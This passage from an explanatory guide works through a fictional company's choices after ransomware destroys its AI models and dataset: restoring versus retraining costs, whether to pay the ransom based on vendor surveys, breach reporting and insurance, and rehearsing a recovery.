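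| Claims sorter: newer base | $18,000 | $900 | $10,000 | 35 days, $70,000 | $98,900 |
| Reply writer: restore old version | $1,200 | none | none | 60 days, $24,000 | $25,200 |
| Reply writer: retrain | $7,200 | $2,400 | none | 10 days, $4,000 | $13,600 |
| Reply writer: newer base | $25,200 | $8,000 | none | 30 days, $12,000 | $45,200 |
| Call summarizer: retrain | $30,000 | $900 | none | 35 days, $1,750 | $32,650 |
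| Call summarizer: newer base | $3,600 | none | none | 5 days, $250 | $3,850 |

Restoring a trusted copy of a model still in use is nearly always better than retraining it. Larkfield restores the claims sorter from Sunday's copy, which has the same hash as the version the appliance makers approved in June, so they don't need to approve it again. Retraining would cost about $20,000 even if it took only a week and didn't need the makers' approval.

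The decision is closer for the reply writer. Wednesday's version is gone, but Larkfield can immediately restore the previous one from Sunday's copy. That version wasn't trained on a new range of dishwashers, so staff have to write those replies themselves, at a cost of $400 a day. Retraining now costs $12,400 more than restoring the old version, including ten days of staff-written replies. Waiting for the next planned update would cost that much after 31 days, and the update is 60 days away, so retraining now is cheaper. If the update were due within a month, waiting would cost less.

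For the call summarizer, Larkfield switches to a current public model with written instructions and no fine-tuning. This model summarizes the hundred old calls as well as the old one did. Larkfield chose not to retrain because nobody had kept the old settings, so the team would have had to search for good ones again, and because a commercial model was already doing the job for an extra $50 a day.

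One day is optimistic for the sorter, since Fenix24's clients needed at least 72 hours after the login work to get a minimal set of systems running. But a slow start rarely changes which option is cheapest, because it delays them all by about the same amount.

Larkfield restores the dataset from Sunday's backup. Staff made 1,600 corrections after that backup, and Larkfield gets 1,200 of them back from the outside firm. Redoing the other 400, all from Thursday, would take 33 hours and cost $5,000. Larkfield abandons them because they are less than 1% of a dataset of 60,000. It also restores Sunday's copy of the index and adds the few manuals that have arrived since.

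### Whether to pay the ransom

The intruder demands $140,000, which Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives as the median demand for victims with less than $50 million in annual revenue. The report puts their median payment at $50,000. Larkfield has no reason to pay, because it can recover its models for about $21,000 and has to investigate the break-in and clean its machines either way.

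A company with no copy of its dataset has a harder choice, and the surveys don't show clearly what it would get back by paying. In the Sophos survey, run by the research company Vanson Bourne, 48% of the 1,214 organizations with encrypted data paid and got data back, and only 2% got nothing back by any means. These figures don't show how often payment failed, because a victim that paid in vain and then restored from backup is in neither group. The survey also doesn't show how much data the payers recovered. *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, among large companies that disclosed both the demand and the payment, one in five paid more than the attackers had first demanded.

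Companies that sell backup products report worse results from paying ransoms. In a Commvault survey of 411 organizations in Australia and New Zealand, 36% of those that had paid said it had failed because the attackers either didn't restore access or came back for more money (Tarre, 2026, *Many ANZ ransomware victims still pay, study finds*). Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* cites the company's own 2025 survey, in which only 10% of those who paid recovered more than 90% of their data and most recovered less than half.

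Attackers often demand more money after a victim pays. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) found that 54% of affected organizations paid and that 37% of the payers faced another demand. Proofpoint sells email security, and its survey covered 953 security staff in 12 countries, according to クラウド Watch's *日本企業の7割がランサムウェア感染の経験あり、支払っても約4割が追加要求に直面* (2026). Some payers never recover their files because the attackers' decryption tools contain coding errors, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

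The surveys also differ on how many victims pay. Paubox's *Why 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay last year* cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon which imply that 31% paid in 2025, while Sophos's figure is 48%. This is probably partly because Sophos leaves out victims whose data the attackers failed to encrypt.

Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) argues that averages are a poor guide. Coveware, a Veeam company that handles ransomware cases, describes a January 2020 case involving a type of ransomware it had considered fairly reliable. The attackers disappeared for several weeks in the middle of negotiations, and when they returned, they said a virus had made their whole team ill.

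All the companies that published these surveys, including Verizon, sell ransomware protection or recovery services, so they benefit if people think paying a ransom is not worth the risk. The true results of paying may be somewhat better than the worst figures. But partial recovery is less useful to a model's owner than to most victims, because half of a weights file won't run, though a company can still train on half of a dataset.

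Larkfield would therefore consider paying only for something it couldn't replace, and only after the attackers had decrypted a few large sample files. It would also need a lawyer, because paying a group under government sanctions can be illegal.

### Reporting and insurance

Losing personal data can count as a data breach even if nobody stole it. Under the GDPR, an organization must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Larkfield's dataset contains customers' names and complaints, so the 72 hours start on Thursday night. Larkfield's contracts with the appliance makers may set a shorter deadline. NIST warns that notification rules depend on the sector and location and change often, so the team should name someone in the recovery plan to check them.

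The team should also call the insurer on the first day, since many policies require the insurer's consent before the company hires outside help or pays a ransom. Staff should record their hours and the chip time they use. In the Beijing case, those two items made up the whole audited loss. Policies differ on whether they cover the cost of retraining a model, so it is worth asking the insurer before an attack.

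### Rehearsing a recovery

A rehearsal should start with empty machines that have no connection to the existing cluster, and with somebody other than the person who set up the backups. Larkfield's plan is to restore the claims sorter this way and run its tests. If two engineers spend a day on it and rent an eight-chip server for 24 hours, that costs about $2,900. They write down:

- how long it takes until people can log in, until the sorter gives its first correct answer, and until it passes all its tests
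- the date of the newest correction in the restored dataset
- which files are missing or have the wrong hash
- everything they had to fetch from the old cluster or ask a particular colleague about.

The last item is often the most useful, because after a real attack the cluster is gone and the colleague may be on holiday.

NIST recommends testing recovery plans "periodically" but doesn't give an interval. The consultancy CRA suggests restoring a random sample of files every month to detect damage that has gone unnoticed. For a company like Larkfield, a full rehearsal once a year is probably enough, with another after any big change to its storage or logins.

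Most organizations overestimate how well a restore will go. Veeam surveyed more than 900 IT, security and risk leaders for a 2026 report, and 90% said they were confident they could recover from an attack. But only 28% of ransomware victims had fully restored their data, and victims recovered an average of 72% of the affected data, according to IT Pro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery*.

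Fenix24 reports worse results. Only four of its more than 800 clients came close to their own recovery targets of 24 to 48 hours, and only for part of their operations. In 38% of the cases where backups survived, they couldn't support the recovery. Some were too old or already corrupt, and others would have taken longer to restore than rebuilding the systems. In 38% of all cases, the network was too slow to move the volume of data involved. Rehearsing the recovery would have exposed most of these faults.

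Companies that call in specialists have probably had unusually bad attacks. The Sophos survey covered victims of all kinds, and 55% said they had fully recovered within a week. The other 45% took longer, so a team needs evidence to support a recovery target of a day or two.

The most encouraging numbers come from the backup company Keepit (2026), which reports from its own records that nine in ten of its enterprise customers have tested a bulk restore. But these customers already pay for backups, and the data comes from online business software, which is simpler to restore than a model with a base, an adapter and an index. Channel Insider's *Keepit* adds that 90% of all restores were downloads of a single file. Restoring single files teaches a team where its backups are, but not how long it takes to restore 20 TB or which parts must be restored first.

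Larkfield's first rehearsal stops after 40 minutes because the engineers can't get the backup account's password. It is stored in a password manager that runs on the cluster they are pretending to have lost.
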